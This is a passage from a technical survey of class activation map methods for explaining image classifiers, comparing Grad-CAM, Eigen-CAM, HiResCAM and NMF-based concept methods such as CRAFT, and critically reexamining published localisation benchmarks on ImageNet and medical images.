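Neither method has a guarantee for a head with several layers, such as VGG-16's. With ReLUs between the layers, the gradient at one position depends on the activations at other positions. Removing one patch can switch off a unit in the head and change how much every other patch matters, so no single set of weights describes the network exactly. Draelos and Carin recommend CAM for networks with an averaging head and HiResCAM for any network that ends in one linear layer. Their proof applies only to the last convolutional layer, although users can apply Grad-CAM and HiResCAM to earlier ones.

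### Are gradients too noisy?

Muhammad and Yeasin argue for Eigen-CAM partly because gradients are "noisy by nature". This is a good argument against input gradients, which pass through every layer of the network, but a weak one against Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer, especially for networks with an averaging head. There, the gradients are the classifier's weights divided by a constant, so they are the same for every photograph and contain no noise.

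Arrighi and colleagues added faint random noise to photographs and measured how similar the maps were before and after, on a scale where 1 means identical. For standard networks trained on 50 ImageNet classes, Eigen-CAM was much steadier, scoring 0.61 against Grad-CAM's 0.38. On CIFAR-10, a set of very small photographs, Grad-CAM was slightly steadier, with 0.54 against 0.49. For networks trained with two other objectives, Eigen-CAM was steadier on both sets.

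Eigen-CAM's maps therefore do tend to be more stable. A plausible reason is that Grad-CAM subtracts some channels from others. When large positive and negative values nearly cancel, a small change in the activations can visibly change what remains. This cannot happen in ordinary uncentred Eigen-CAM, which has no negative weights. Noisy gradients are an unlikely reason, because all these networks had averaging heads, so Grad-CAM's weights stayed fixed unless the predicted class changed.

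The objection is stronger for maps from early layers and for heads with several layers, where the gradients depend on the image. *Smooth Grad-CAM++* (2019) deals with noise by averaging the gradients from many slightly altered copies of the image, which requires many more passes through the network. Wang and colleagues also object that gradients can vanish where a function flattens out. The softmax function flattens out when the network is very confident, which is one reason to compute Grad-CAM from the logit instead of the probability, as Selvaraju and colleagues do.

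Wang and colleagues also found a case where the weights themselves seemed wrong. Grad-CAM gave three channels weights of 0.035, 0.027 and 0.021 for one photograph, but the channel with the largest weight raised the class score least when only its region was visible. This shows that a gradient can be a poor measure of a channel's total effect. However, a heavily masked photograph is unlike anything in the training data, so its score may not measure the channel's effect in the original photograph either.

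Redundancy, where several channels carry the same information, affects Eigen-CAM more than gradient methods, although Muhammad and Yeasin also criticise gradient methods for ignoring it. In the four-position example, suppose the network has five identical copies of the cat channel and gives each a fifth of the original weight. The logits stay the same for every image, and the Grad-CAM map for "cat" does not change either. But the cat's total squared activation rises from 4 to 20, which is more than the dog's 18, so Eigen-CAM's highlight moves from the dog to the cat.

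### Does the classification have to be right?

According to Muhammad and Yeasin, methods that work backwards from the output depend on the network being right and give wrong or distorted maps when it makes a mistake. In one of their examples, VGG-16 gave "dogsled" a probability of 54 per cent and "collie" 13 per cent, but Eigen-CAM highlighted the collie. They count this as a success that the other methods could not match.

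A Grad-CAM map for "dogsled" is meant to show the evidence for that answer, even if it is wrong. Someone looking for the dog can request a map for "collie". In the four-position example, the model answers "cat", but the map for "dog" still highlights both dog positions.

Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat too slightly for a person to notice. VGG-16 then gave "airliner" a probability above 99.99 per cent. The probabilities of "boxer" and "tiger cat" were practically zero, yet the Grad-CAM maps for these classes still highlighted the dog and the cat. This can happen because the gradients measure how the logit would change, so they need not be small when the logit is low.

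A rescaled Grad-CAM map can therefore also look convincing for a class that is not in the photograph. In one of their localisation tests, Selvaraju and colleagues reduced this risk by rejecting a class if its map's highest value was below a threshold.

Maps of a network's mistakes can also help people improve it. Selvaraju and colleagues trained VGG-16 on photographs from an image search to tell doctors from nurses. The network was 82 per cent accurate on a more general test set, where it misclassified several female doctors and male nurses. Grad-CAM showed that the network relied on faces and hairstyles. In the training photographs, 78 per cent of the doctors were men and 93 per cent of the nurses were women. After the researchers added more male nurses and female doctors to the training set, without making it larger, accuracy rose to 90 per cent.

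Eigen-CAM has an advantage when the goal is to find an object whose class is unknown. Grad-CAM needs a class, and using the predicted one can highlight the wrong place when the prediction is wrong. However, Eigen-CAM is less useful for explaining why the network made a mistake, because its map does not depend on the predicted class.

### Models without a simple class score

Selvaraju and colleagues note that Grad-CAM works with any output for which the software can compute a gradient, not only a class. They used it on a network that answers questions about photographs, including one of a fire hydrant with a red base and a yellow cap. When the question was "What color is the firehydrant?", the map highlighted the base for the answer "red", the cap for "yellow", and the whole hydrant for "yellow and red".

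An object detector predicts a position and a class for every box it draws, and Eshghi and colleagues note that the score to explain can come from either. With a gradient-based method, the user must therefore choose which detection to explain and whether to explain its class or its position. Eigen-CAM doesn't require this choice, which makes it convenient for a quick look at a detector. But its single map covers the whole scene, so it cannot show why the detector drew a particular box.

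In a model such as CLIP, which compares images with text, the score can be the similarity between the photograph and a caption. Grad-CAM then gives a different map for each caption, while Eigen-CAM applied to the image part of the network gives the same map for every caption.

Embedding models are harder to explain with gradients because they turn an image into a list of numbers that don't correspond to classes. Arrighi and colleagues trained such models to place images of the same class close together. To use Grad-CAM, they had to train a separate linear classifier on the frozen backbone. Their Grad-CAM maps therefore show what this classifier used, which may differ from what makes the model place two images close together. Eigen-CAM worked on the same models without changes.

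### Speed and access to the network

Piland and colleagues measured the average time needed to make one map on a single graphics card, an Nvidia RTX A6000.

| Method | Passes through the network | Needs a score to explain | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | One forward, one backward | Yes | 49 ms |
| Grad-CAM | One forward, one backward | Yes | 52 ms |
| HiResCAM | One forward, one backward | Yes | 57 ms |
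| Eigen-CAM | One forward | No | 79 ms |
| Score-CAM | One forward, plus one per channel | Yes | 1,160 ms |

Eigen-CAM took about 50 per cent longer than Grad-CAM, and Score-CAM took 22 times as long, although neither uses gradients. Grad-CAM's backward pass is short because it only has to reach the last convolutional layer, while Eigen-CAM has to decompose the activation matrix. Common Eigen-CAM implementations compute every component but use only the first. Computing only that one, for example by repeated multiplication, could reduce the gap.

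The difference between Grad-CAM's 52 milliseconds and Eigen-CAM's 79 hardly matters for a single photograph. Making maps one at a time for ImageNet's 50,000 validation images would take about 43 minutes with Grad-CAM, 65 minutes with Eigen-CAM and 16 hours with Score-CAM.

Eigen-CAM's practical advantage is that it needs only the activations of one layer, so it can run on software that cannot compute gradients. For a network with an averaging head, however, CAM doesn't need a backward pass either. It uses only the activations and the classifier's weights, and it gives the same class-specific map as Grad-CAM.

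## Can a decomposed map be tied to the model's output?

A decomposed map can be tied to the model's output by measuring how much each pattern affects a class score. After splitting the activations into a few patterns, an analyst can find which ones raised the score for "cat" and which lowered it. However, these measurements cover only the part of the activations that the patterns reproduce, and an important pattern can still have a misleading heat map.

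### Scoring one pattern

NMF leaves a residual R, so the activation matrix is A = HW + R. Pattern j has a map (column j of H) and a mix of channels (row j of W). If Gᵢₘ is the gradient of the class logit y for channel m at position i, the chain rule gives:

∂y/∂Hᵢⱼ = Σₘ Gᵢₘ·Wⱼₘ

This is how fast the logit rises as pattern j gets stronger at position i. Multiplying it by the pattern's actual strength and adding up the positions gives the pattern's score:

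sⱼ = Σᵢ Hᵢⱼ·(∂y/∂Hᵢⱼ)

Another way is to subtract pattern j from the activations, run the classifier head again and record how far the logit falls. The two results agree exactly if the head averages each feature map and then applies one linear layer, but they can differ if the head contains ReLUs, because a gradient describes only the effect of small changes.

In the image with a dog, a cat and a shared fur channel, NMF produced the patterns (3, 0, 2) and (0, 2, 2), with the maps (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0). The cat logit weighted the average dog, cat and fur activations by −0.5, 1 and 0.5, so the gradients are −0.125, 0.25 and 0.125 at every position. The dog pattern scores −0.25 and the cat pattern scores 0.75. These scores add up to the cat logit of 0.5. The two maps are the same for every class, and only the scores change.

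### Grouping the activations of one image

In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues used this approach to make the classifier GoogLeNet easier to inspect. They applied NMF to one image's activations, as in Deep Feature Factorization, and scored each resulting group by multiplying activations by gradients. A viewer can then examine a handful of groups, each with a map and an estimated effect on each class.

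They also point out that the matrix to factorise should depend on the question. Factorising the activations summarises what the network detected, factorising the gradients summarises what would change its output, and factorising the attributions (each activation's estimated contribution to the output) summarises what produced the current output. Their own groups came from the activations, so a strong pattern gets a group even if it has no effect on the class.

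The groups are also specific to one image, and Olah and colleagues advise against reusing them on another. They call their interfaces speculative and accept that many attribution methods are unreliable, but they trust attribution between neighbouring layers, where the relationship is close to linear.

### Testing the patterns by editing a network

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, factorised attributions instead. Their network plays CoinRun, a video game in which a character must avoid enemies and buzzsaws to reach a coin. They explained the value function, the output that estimates the network's chance of success.

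They used integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient F′ of the output while scaling the activations up from zero:

attribution = A ⊙ ∫₀¹ F′(αA) dα

The attributions add up exactly to the difference between the output for A and the output for all-zero activations. Some attributions are negative, which NMF does not allow, so the researchers separated the positive and negative parts and stacked them as extra rows. With four patterns, they found one each for buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and the character or enemies moving right. Factorising the activations themselves gave less relevant patterns when the number of patterns was small.

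They checked two of these patterns by editing the network. If v is a pattern's mix of channels, multiplying the activations by I − vvᵀ/‖v‖² removes their component along v. They built this multiplication into the next layer's weights and had each version play 10,000 levels. The table gives the percentage of levels each version failed, by cause.

| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
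|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Buzzsaw pattern removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Left-moving enemy pattern removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Removing a pattern and measuring the change in failures gives much stronger evidence than a plausible picture. Removing the buzzsaw pattern made buzzsaw failures 34 times as common and left other failures almost unchanged. Removing the left-moving pattern also increased collisions with enemies moving right, possibly because enemies can change direction.

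However, the edited network still failed far less often than the original network did with invisible buzzsaws, so it must have had other ways to detect them. The factorisation may have added little here, because each pattern consisted almost entirely of one channel, and switching off that channel would have had nearly the same effect.

### Ranking patterns across a class

Scores for one image cannot show which patterns a network generally uses to recognise a class. Researchers usually call these patterns concepts. ACE, an early automatic method for finding them, cuts photographs of a class into segments and groups the segments' activations with k-means, which assigns each segment to exactly one concept.

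In *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) propose ICE, which replaces this clustering with matrix factorisation. "Invertible" means that the analyst can turn the concepts back into approximate activations and run the rest of the network on them. *Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree* (2022) notes that this lets the analyst measure how much information the explanation loses. Zhang and colleagues compared several factorisations and found that NMF was the most faithful to the original network and the easiest to interpret.

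CRAFT, from Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, also uses NMF but applies it to crops. It works as follows:

1. Collect images that the network assigns to a class, including those it gets wrong.
2. Cut random crops from them and enlarge each crop to the network's input size.
3. Run the crops through the network and average each crop's activations over all positions.
4. Factorise the resulting matrix, which has one row per crop, into 25 concepts.
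5. Vary the concepts' strengths at random and measure how much each one affects the class score.

The last step uses total Sobol indices, which come from sensitivity analysis. The software multiplies each concept's strength by a random number Mⱼ between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations from the altered strengths, and computes the class score Y. The total Sobol index of concept j is:

Sⱼ = E[Var(Y | all M except Mⱼ)] / Var(Y)

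The index for Mⱼ is the variance of the score when Mⱼ varies and the other multipliers are held fixed, averaged over many settings of those other multipliers and divided by the score's total variance. An effect that depends on two concepts together counts towards both, so the indices can add up to more than 1.

For the dog and cat patterns, the cat logit is Y = −0.25M₁ + 0.75M₂. The second term has nine times the variance of the first, so the indices are 0.1 for the dog and 0.9 for the cat. The index measures the size of an effect but not its direction, so the dog's 0.1 could be mistaken for weak support for "cat" when the dog pattern actually lowers the cat logit. Reporting the signed score sⱼ next to the index would prevent this mistake.

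Fel and colleagues compared the Sobol ranking with one based on TCAV, an older score that uses the gradient along a concept's direction. They removed concepts from the rebuilt activations in order of importance, using 100,000 ImageNet images and a ResNet-50. The class score fell faster with the Sobol ranking, and rose faster when they added concepts back. This favours Sobol indices, but the test isn't very independent, because the indices come from weakening the same concepts in the same rebuilt activations.

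They also tested whether the explanations help people predict a network's answers. Participants trained with explanations, then guessed the network's output for new images without seeing explanations. The table shows their accuracy divided by that of people who trained without explanations.

| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
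| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT, concepts and maps | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

CRAFT helped most in the husky task, where the network had a bias for participants to discover, and showing maps alongside the concepts helped further. CRAFT's advantage in the leaves task is small, since two simpler gradient methods scored 1.13. In the fox task, participants who saw CRAFT's explanations did worse than those who saw none. Each CRAFT and ACE group had only about 20 to 30 people, so small differences are weak evidence.

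### Which decomposition gives the best concepts?

*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin et al., 2023) shows that the common decomposition methods all solve the same problem, A ≈ HW, under different restrictions. K-means allows only one pattern per row. PCA requires the patterns to be at right angles, and NMF forbids negative numbers. A sparse autoencoder limits how many patterns can be active in each row.

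They compared three of the methods on ten ImageNet classes, with 16,000 images per class. The table gives their results for ResNet-50.

| Measure | PCA | K-means | NMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error (lower is better) | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Sparsity (higher is better) | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| Change in patterns between subsets of images (lower is better) | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Distance from the original distribution (lower is better) | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
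| Implausibility of rebuilt activations (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

PCA is mathematically guaranteed to have the lowest error, but its patterns change most when the images change. This may be because a small change in the data can swap or mix two components with similar variance. NMF's error is only slightly higher, and its patterns are much more stable. Fel and colleagues prefer it as a compromise, and their examples of NMF concepts are easy to recognise. They also note that PCA can miss a feature shared by every image of a class, such as a dog's head, because centring the data removes whatever does not vary.

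None of these five measures uses the class score, so the results show which method describes the activations well, and the importance of each pattern must be tested separately. For scoring importance, the paper shows that several methods, including removal and activation times gradient, are theoretically the best possible on three faithfulness tests when the patterns come from the penultimate layer. The simple scores agree there because only a linear layer follows.

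CRAFT assumes that activations are never negative, and *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) keeps this assumption when it describes the method. Vision transformers can have negative activations, but sparse autoencoders can handle these and can learn far more patterns than a layer has channels. Fel, Wang and colleagues used the same two-step approach with a different decomposition when they built a dictionary for DINOv2 and scored its entries for a linear classifier.

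### Adding the class before the decomposition

Eigen-Grad-CAM reverses the order of the two steps. It multiplies each activation by its gradient for the chosen class and then takes the first principal component of the products. In the original dog-and-cat example, where plain Eigen-CAM showed only the dog, the gradient for "cat" was zero in the dog channel. The dog's products are therefore all zero, and the map shows only the cat.

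The method can fail when some evidence counts against the class. With an averaging head, each channel has one gradient gₘ for all positions. If aₘ is the channel's column of activations, the uncentred map is, apart from scale, the first eigenvector of:

Σₘ gₘ²·aₘaₘᵀ

The map uses only the squares of the gradients, so reversing a gradient's sign does not change the map. A channel that lowers the class score therefore affects the map in the same way as one that raises the score by the same amount. In the fur example, the dog positions lower the cat logit, but the uncentred map for "cat" shows the dog at full brightness and the cat at 85 per cent, while Grad-CAM shows only the cat.

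Centring the products separates the two animals in this example, but which one appears then depends on an arbitrary sign. *Seg-Eigen-CAM* sets the sign using the strongest response, which may be evidence against the class. Comparing the map with the plain sum of the products at each position would reveal the error.

Omae and Takahashi (2025) designed PCA-Grad-CAM for a different purpose. Their paper, *Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers*, deals with networks that contain a PCA step. Some researchers add this step to a classifier and follow it with a support vector machine (SVM), a simple classifier that can work well with little training data. The PCA runs on a dense layer's outputs, which have no spatial grid, so its components have no maps of their own.

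For component b, with value p_b, the method adds up the gradients of p_b over each feature map and uses the total as that map's weight. This is Grad-CAM with the component's value in place of the class score. The method produces two maps per component, one for regions that raise p_b and one for regions that lower it. Reversing the component's sign only swaps the two maps, so the arbitrary choice of sign doesn't affect which regions are marked. For a network that distinguishes dogs from cats, one map of the first component marked cats' faces and the other marked dogs' faces.

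The component is part of the model here, because the SVM uses it to choose the class. Its map shows what changed the component, but the component's effect on the class still needs a separate score. Omae and Takahashi tested the maps by removing and restoring pixels and tracking the component's value. On CIFAR-10 and a set of chest X-rays, the maps beat a random order when restoring pixels but not significantly when removing them. These results suggest that the highlighted regions were enough to reflect the component's value but probably weren't the only ones that mattered.

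Their VGG-16 network also gives every position its own weights in the first dense layer. Draelos and Carin showed that averaging gradients can misplace evidence in such networks, and summing them causes the same problem.

### What the residual can hide

A decomposition can reproduce most of the activations and still miss most of the evidence for a class. With only one pattern, the map for the fur example is (3.57, 3.57, 1.46, 0), which accounts for 81 per cent of the squared activation. That pattern contributes only 0.06 to the cat logit of 0.5, because it mostly describes the dog. The other 0.44, or 88 per cent, is in the residual.

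Residuals in real networks are large. For NMF, the reconstruction errors in the 2023 comparison ranged from 0.57 to 0.75 across three networks. If this measure is the length of the error divided by the length of the activations, the patterns failed to capture between 32 and 56 per cent of the squared activation. Some of the missing part may be irrelevant to the class, but we cannot tell how much from the error alone.

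CRAFT leaves the residual out when it computes importance, because it runs the head on activations rebuilt from the concepts. A concept with an index of 0.9 therefore accounts for 90 per cent of the variation in the score computed from the rebuilt activations, which may differ from the model's actual score. A simple check is to compare the class score for the original activations, A, with the score for the rebuilt ones, HW. If the two differ widely, the concepts don't explain the prediction, even if their importance ranking is clear. ICE's fidelity measure serves this purpose.

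The residual may also matter most for unusual images. In one CoinRun frame, the network mistook the character for a buzzsaw, and its estimated chance of success fell from 94 to 85 per cent. Hilton and colleagues found that in such frames a significant part of the attribution often lay outside their patterns. They suspect that these frames had little influence on the factorisation because they are rare. Their interface shows the residual as an extra feature, so a viewer can see that the patterns leave out some of the attribution.

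### Does an important pattern have a reliable map?

With an averaging head, every position counts equally, so a pattern's map does show where its contribution comes from.

This is no longer true if the head weights positions differently. In the earlier example with two cats, only the first affected the score. A cat pattern would be important, but its map would show both cats equally. Multiplying each value Hᵢⱼ by its own derivative ∂y/∂Hᵢⱼ, without summing over positions, gives a map of only the first cat. HiResCAM makes the same correction to Grad-CAM.

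CRAFT needs an extra step to make maps because each row of its H corresponds to a crop. For a new image, it keeps W fixed and finds the non-negative concept strengths that best reproduce the image's activations. It then computes how each strength changes with the activations and backpropagates the gradients towards the pixels. The resulting map shows why the network detected the concept. Only the concept's importance depends on the class, so the map does not show which parts of the concept affected the model's output for that class.

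In one example, a network classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as "shovel". Fel and colleagues identified the two most influential concepts as dirt and ski trousers, which are common in photographs of people shovelling snow. These concepts are more informative than a single heat map over the astronaut. However, a person supplied the names, and the map of the "ski trousers" concept cannot show whether its name is right.

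Even an exact map at the last layer may not mark the pixels the evidence came from, as with the DINOv2 patterns that depended on an animal but were active elsewhere in the image.

### How the number of patterns changes the scores

Using more patterns can change the scores even if the network and the image stay the same. In the fur example, using one pattern gave a contribution of 0.06, while using two gave contributions of −0.25 and 0.75. If a third pattern divided the cat into a head and a body that contributed 0.375 each, the total Sobol indices would be 0.41 for each half of the cat and 0.18 for the dog. The dog's index would rise from 0.1 to 0.18, although its pattern and its effect on the logit would be unchanged.

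Indices from studies that used different numbers of patterns are therefore not comparable. Signed contributions are easier to compare, because when the model's output layer is linear, the contributions of the cat's head and body still add up to the whole cat's 0.75.

Fel and colleagues used 25 concepts in all their CRAFT experiments, so their results do not show how sensitive the rankings are to this choice. When a concept is too broad, they take the 10 per cent of crops where it is strongest and factorise those crops' activations from an earlier layer. In a test where non-experts had to spot the crop that didn't belong, this raised accuracy from 61 to 67 per cent. This is evidence that the concepts became more coherent, but the test did not measure whether the importance scores stay stable.

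NMF's starting values can also affect the scores. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that the solution isn't guaranteed to be unique, although their deletion and insertion results varied little over five runs. Runs with similar curves could still have found different concepts, or the same concepts with different contributions.

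## Which maps locate objects better?

No map locates objects best in every test. In Muhammad and Yeasin's own ImageNet comparison, Eigen-CAM beat Grad-CAM by 9 to 28 points. But they scored Eigen-CAM by an easier rule than the other methods, and a fixed shape in the middle of the picture does about as well on the same kind of test. Later tests by other researchers gave conflicting results about which of the two methods is better. The result depends on the network, how the software turns a map into a box, and whether a wrong class counts as a miss.

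### Overlap, pointing and top-1 error

Intersection over union (IoU) is the area that a predicted region P shares with the true region G, divided by the total area the two cover:

IoU = |P ∩ G| / |P ∪ G|

Suppose an object's true box is 100 by 100 pixels. The predicted box has the same height and vertical position but is 120 pixels wide and shares only 80 columns with the true one. The overlap is 8,000 pixels and the combined area is 10,000 + 12,000 − 8,000 = 14,000, so the IoU is 0.57. Most box tests require an IoU of at least 0.5, so this box counts as correct. If it were also 20 pixels too low, the overlap would fall to 6,400 pixels and the IoU to 0.41, and it would count as a miss. Twenty pixels is little more than one grid cell on VGG-16's last convolutional layer.

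The rule is strict for small boxes and lenient for large ones. A box around a dog's head fails if it covers less than half of the dog's box, even though it lies entirely inside it. A box around the whole picture passes whenever the object's box fills at least half of the picture.

Medical studies often report the Dice score as well, which is 2|P ∩ G| / (|P| + |G|). It is never lower than the IoU, and for the first box above it is 0.73. *Benchmarking Class Activation Map Methods for Explainable Brain Hemorrhage Classification* (2025) uses both scores and adds a "loose hit rate", which counts any overlap between the map and the lesion as a hit, so a map that marked the entire scan would score 100 per cent.

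The pointing game needs no threshold because it checks whether the map's brightest pixel lies on the object and ignores the rest of the map. A randomly chosen pixel would hit the object with a probability equal to the fraction of the image it fills, so a score of 0.4 is poor for objects that fill half the image but good for lesions that fill a twentieth of it.

Pointing and overlap scores can rank the same maps differently because they reward different things. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* tested maps on a bird dataset and a pet dataset. The paper's own method had the best pointing score on both, while Score-CAM had the best overlap (IoU) on both.

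*Region-CAM* (2025) defines top-1 localisation accuracy as the percentage of images for which the network's first guess at the class is right and the box has an IoU of at least 0.5. The top-1 localisation error is 100 per cent minus this accuracy. A top-5 version relaxes the class condition, so that the true class need only be among the network's five best guesses.

Requiring the predicted class to be correct makes the score depend on the classifier as well as the map. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, VGG-16's first guess was wrong for 31.2 per cent of ImageNet's validation images, so even a perfect map would have a top-1 localisation error of 31.2 per cent on that network. Other tests, such as Wei and colleagues' test of DDT, judge only the box. Eshghi and colleagues warn against directly comparing scores from different measures and datasets, even when both measures have "localisation" in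 their names.

### Eigen-CAM's results on ImageNet

Muhammad and Yeasin tested Eigen-CAM on five classifiers, using all 50,000 validation images. The table gives the percentage error rates they published for Eigen-CAM and four other methods. One of those methods, CNN Fixations, starts from the predicted class and traces the units that contributed to it back through the layers to individual pixels.

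| Network | Eigen-CAM | Grad-CAM | CAM | CNN Fixations | Input gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 53.02 | 71.16 | 67.19 | 65.70 | 65.17 |
| VGG-16 | 47.67 | 56.51 | 57.20 | 55.22 | 61.12 |
| GoogLeNet | 46.28 | 74.26 | 60.09 | 57.53 | 61.31 |
| ResNet-101 | 55.26 | 64.84 | 48.34 | 54.31 | 57.97 |
| DenseNet-121 | 55.07 | 75.29 | 55.37 | 56.72 | 67.49 |

Eigen-CAM has the lowest error on four of the five networks. It beats the next best method by more than 11 points on AlexNet and GoogLeNet. On ResNet-101, CAM beats Eigen-CAM by 7 points and CNN Fixations beats it by 1 point. On DenseNet-121, Eigen-CAM leads CAM by only 0.3 points, although Muhammad and Yeasin describe the improvement as 2.7 per cent.

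### Problems with the comparison

Eigen-CAM and the other methods were scored by different rules. The figures for the other methods come from *CNN Fixations* (Mopuri, Garg and Babu, 2017), which required both a correct class and an IoU of at least 0.5, so every misclassified image counted as a miss. Muhammad and Yeasin scored Eigen-CAM on the box alone, because it does not use a class.

On VGG-16, Eigen-CAM could fall behind Grad-CAM if both were scored by the stricter rule, which requires the right class as well as a good box. Grad-CAM's error of 56.51 per cent means that 43.49 per cent of all images met both conditions. Only about 68.8 per cent had the right class, so Grad-CAM's box was good in about 63 per cent of those. Eigen-CAM's box was good in 52 per cent of all images. If its boxes are equally good whether or not the class is right, its error under the stricter rule would be about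 64 per cent.

Images that a network misclassifies may also be harder to localise, which would help Eigen-CAM under the stricter rule. But Eigen-CAM's boxes would have to be good in 63 per cent of correctly classified images and only 28 per cent of the others to match Grad-CAM. A gap that large is possible but seems unlikely. Muhammad and Yeasin could have settled the question by also reporting Eigen-CAM's score for correctly classified images.

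The Grad-CAM figures have a separate problem. Muhammad and Yeasin write that they took every method's numbers except Grad-CAM's from the earlier paper, but their Grad-CAM numbers match those published by Mopuri and colleagues to two decimals on all five networks. A new experiment would almost certainly have given slightly different numbers.

Draelos and Carin proved that CAM and Grad-CAM give the same map, apart from scale, on networks with an averaging head, such as GoogLeNet, ResNet-101 and DenseNet-121. The numbers are also hard to reconcile with this proof, because Grad-CAM's error is 14, 17 and 20 points higher than CAM's on those three networks, respectively. The maps themselves can't explain the gap if they came from the same layer. Mopuri and colleagues used the threshold from each method's original paper, so different thresholds may explain part of the gap. A different layer or a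 software error could explain the rest.

For these three networks, CAM's error rates are probably a fairer estimate of how well Grad-CAM can perform. Using them, Eigen-CAM's lead shrinks from 28 percentage points to 14 on GoogLeNet and from 20 to 0.3 on DenseNet-121. On ResNet-101, its 10-point lead becomes a 7-point deficit. The easier rule still biases all of these comparisons towards Eigen-CAM.

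CAM's results for AlexNet and VGG-16 come from altered networks because the originals lack the head that CAM requires. Mopuri and colleagues mark these results with a star and say they are not comparable with the others. Muhammad and Yeasin reprint them without the star.

Finally, the thresholds varied. Muhammad and Yeasin do not explain how they chose the threshold for each network. Mopuri and colleagues tuned the threshold for two of the rival methods on a held-out set of images but used published values for CAM and Grad-CAM.

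### What a threshold can do to a score

Suppose an object fills four cells in a row, and a map has the values 0.09, 1, 0.16 and 0.09 in those cells and zero everywhere else. A threshold of 20 per cent keeps only one cell, for an IoU of 0.25. Taking the square root of every value gives 0.3, 1, 0.4 and 0.3, so all four cells pass the threshold and the IoU is 1. The square root adds no information about where the object is, and the original map would also have scored 1 with a threshold of 5 per cent.

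In *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, Choe, Oh and colleagues argue that this effect created several years of apparent progress in weakly supervised localisation, where a network learns from class labels alone and must then draw boxes. Between 2016 and 2019, researchers reported raising top-1 localisation accuracy from CAM's 43.6 per cent to 48.7 on ImageNet, and from 49.4 to 62.3 on CUB, a set of photographs of 200 bird species. Many of the new methods hid parts of the image during training to make the network use more of the object. This spread the bright area over the body instead of the face, so a fixed threshold gave a bigger box.

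To remove the effect, Choe and colleagues try every threshold τ and report the best result over the whole test set. For N images, where box(sₙ, τ) is the box from image n's map and Bₙ is the true box, the score is:

MaxBoxAcc = max over τ of (1/N) · (number of images with IoU(box(sₙ, τ), Bₙ) ≥ 0.5)

They always use the map for the true class, so localisation can count as correct even when the network misclassifies the image. For OpenImages, a dataset with outlined objects, they use pixel average precision instead. This metric averages the share of marked pixels that lie on the object as the threshold falls and the map covers more of the object.

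They retrained CAM and five later methods on three networks and chose each method's settings using the same number of images with hand-drawn boxes. The table shows the averages over the three networks, in per cent.

| Method | ImageNet | CUB | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 63.5 | 68.8 | 59.1 |
| Best of the five later methods | 63.8 | 70.8 | 59.5 |
| Simple network trained on the same few boxes or outlines | 66.3 | 92.0 | 68.7 |
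| Bright spot in the centre of every image | 52.5 | 59.7 | 45.8 |

The later methods were hardly better than CAM. For tuning, Choe and colleagues had set aside ten images per class with hand-drawn boxes on ImageNet, and about five per class on the other two datasets. When they instead used those images to train a simple network, it beat all six methods on average (third row). Training such a network is probably the better choice for someone who only wants to find objects and can draw a few boxes.

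The centre baseline in the last row is the most awkward comparison for Eigen-CAM, because it ignores the image. It puts the same round blob in the middle of every photograph and draws a box around the blob's brightest part. On ImageNet this is right 52.5 per cent of the time, an error of 47.5 per cent, because photographers tend to centre their subjects and the subjects tend to be large.

Eigen-CAM's error on VGG-16 was 47.67 per cent. Its error was about 1 point lower than the centre-guess baseline's on GoogLeNet, and 6 to 8 points higher on the other three networks. This comparison is rough because the baseline had the best possible threshold and Choe and colleagues tested it on 10,000 images instead of 50,000. Both tests scored only the box, however, and by this measure CAM reached 61.1 per cent accuracy on an altered VGG-16, against Eigen-CAM's 52.3 per cent on the standard VGG-16. The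 error rates don't show that Eigen-CAM finds objects better than a guess at the middle of the image, although its maps follow off-centre objects in the published examples.

Finding the best threshold requires the true boxes, so this score is useful for comparing maps but overstates the performance a user will get. *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* proposes choosing the model and threshold with automatically generated boxes instead, which gave results comparable to those from hand-drawn boxes.

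Researchers still use fixed thresholds. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026), which introduces a map called BiCAM for vision transformers, rescales every map from 0 to 1 and cuts it at 0.5. On ImageNet, BiCAM had the highest IoU, 0.54, and covered 93 per cent of the object on average, but had lower precision than a rival, AGCAM. A map with more area above 0.5 would produce the same pattern, so AGCAM might close some of the gap with a lower threshold. *Region-CAM* gives stronger evidence for its method, which beat Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM at every threshold tested.

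### Tests by other researchers

Medical images are a harder test than ImageNet. A tumour or polyp can be small and far from the centre, and the surrounding tissue can also produce strong activations. The pointing game is a common metric for these images because it doesn't require a threshold.

Cerekci, Alis and colleagues (2024), in *Quantitative evaluation of Saliency-Based Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) methods*, tested three maps on mammograms. They trained a ResNet-50 on scans from 2,244 women and tested it on 748 others, half of whom had breast cancer. Three radiologists drew boxes around the tumours while consulting the pathology reports. On images of 512 × 512 pixels, a map scored a hit if its brightest pixel fell in a box or within 15 pixels of one.

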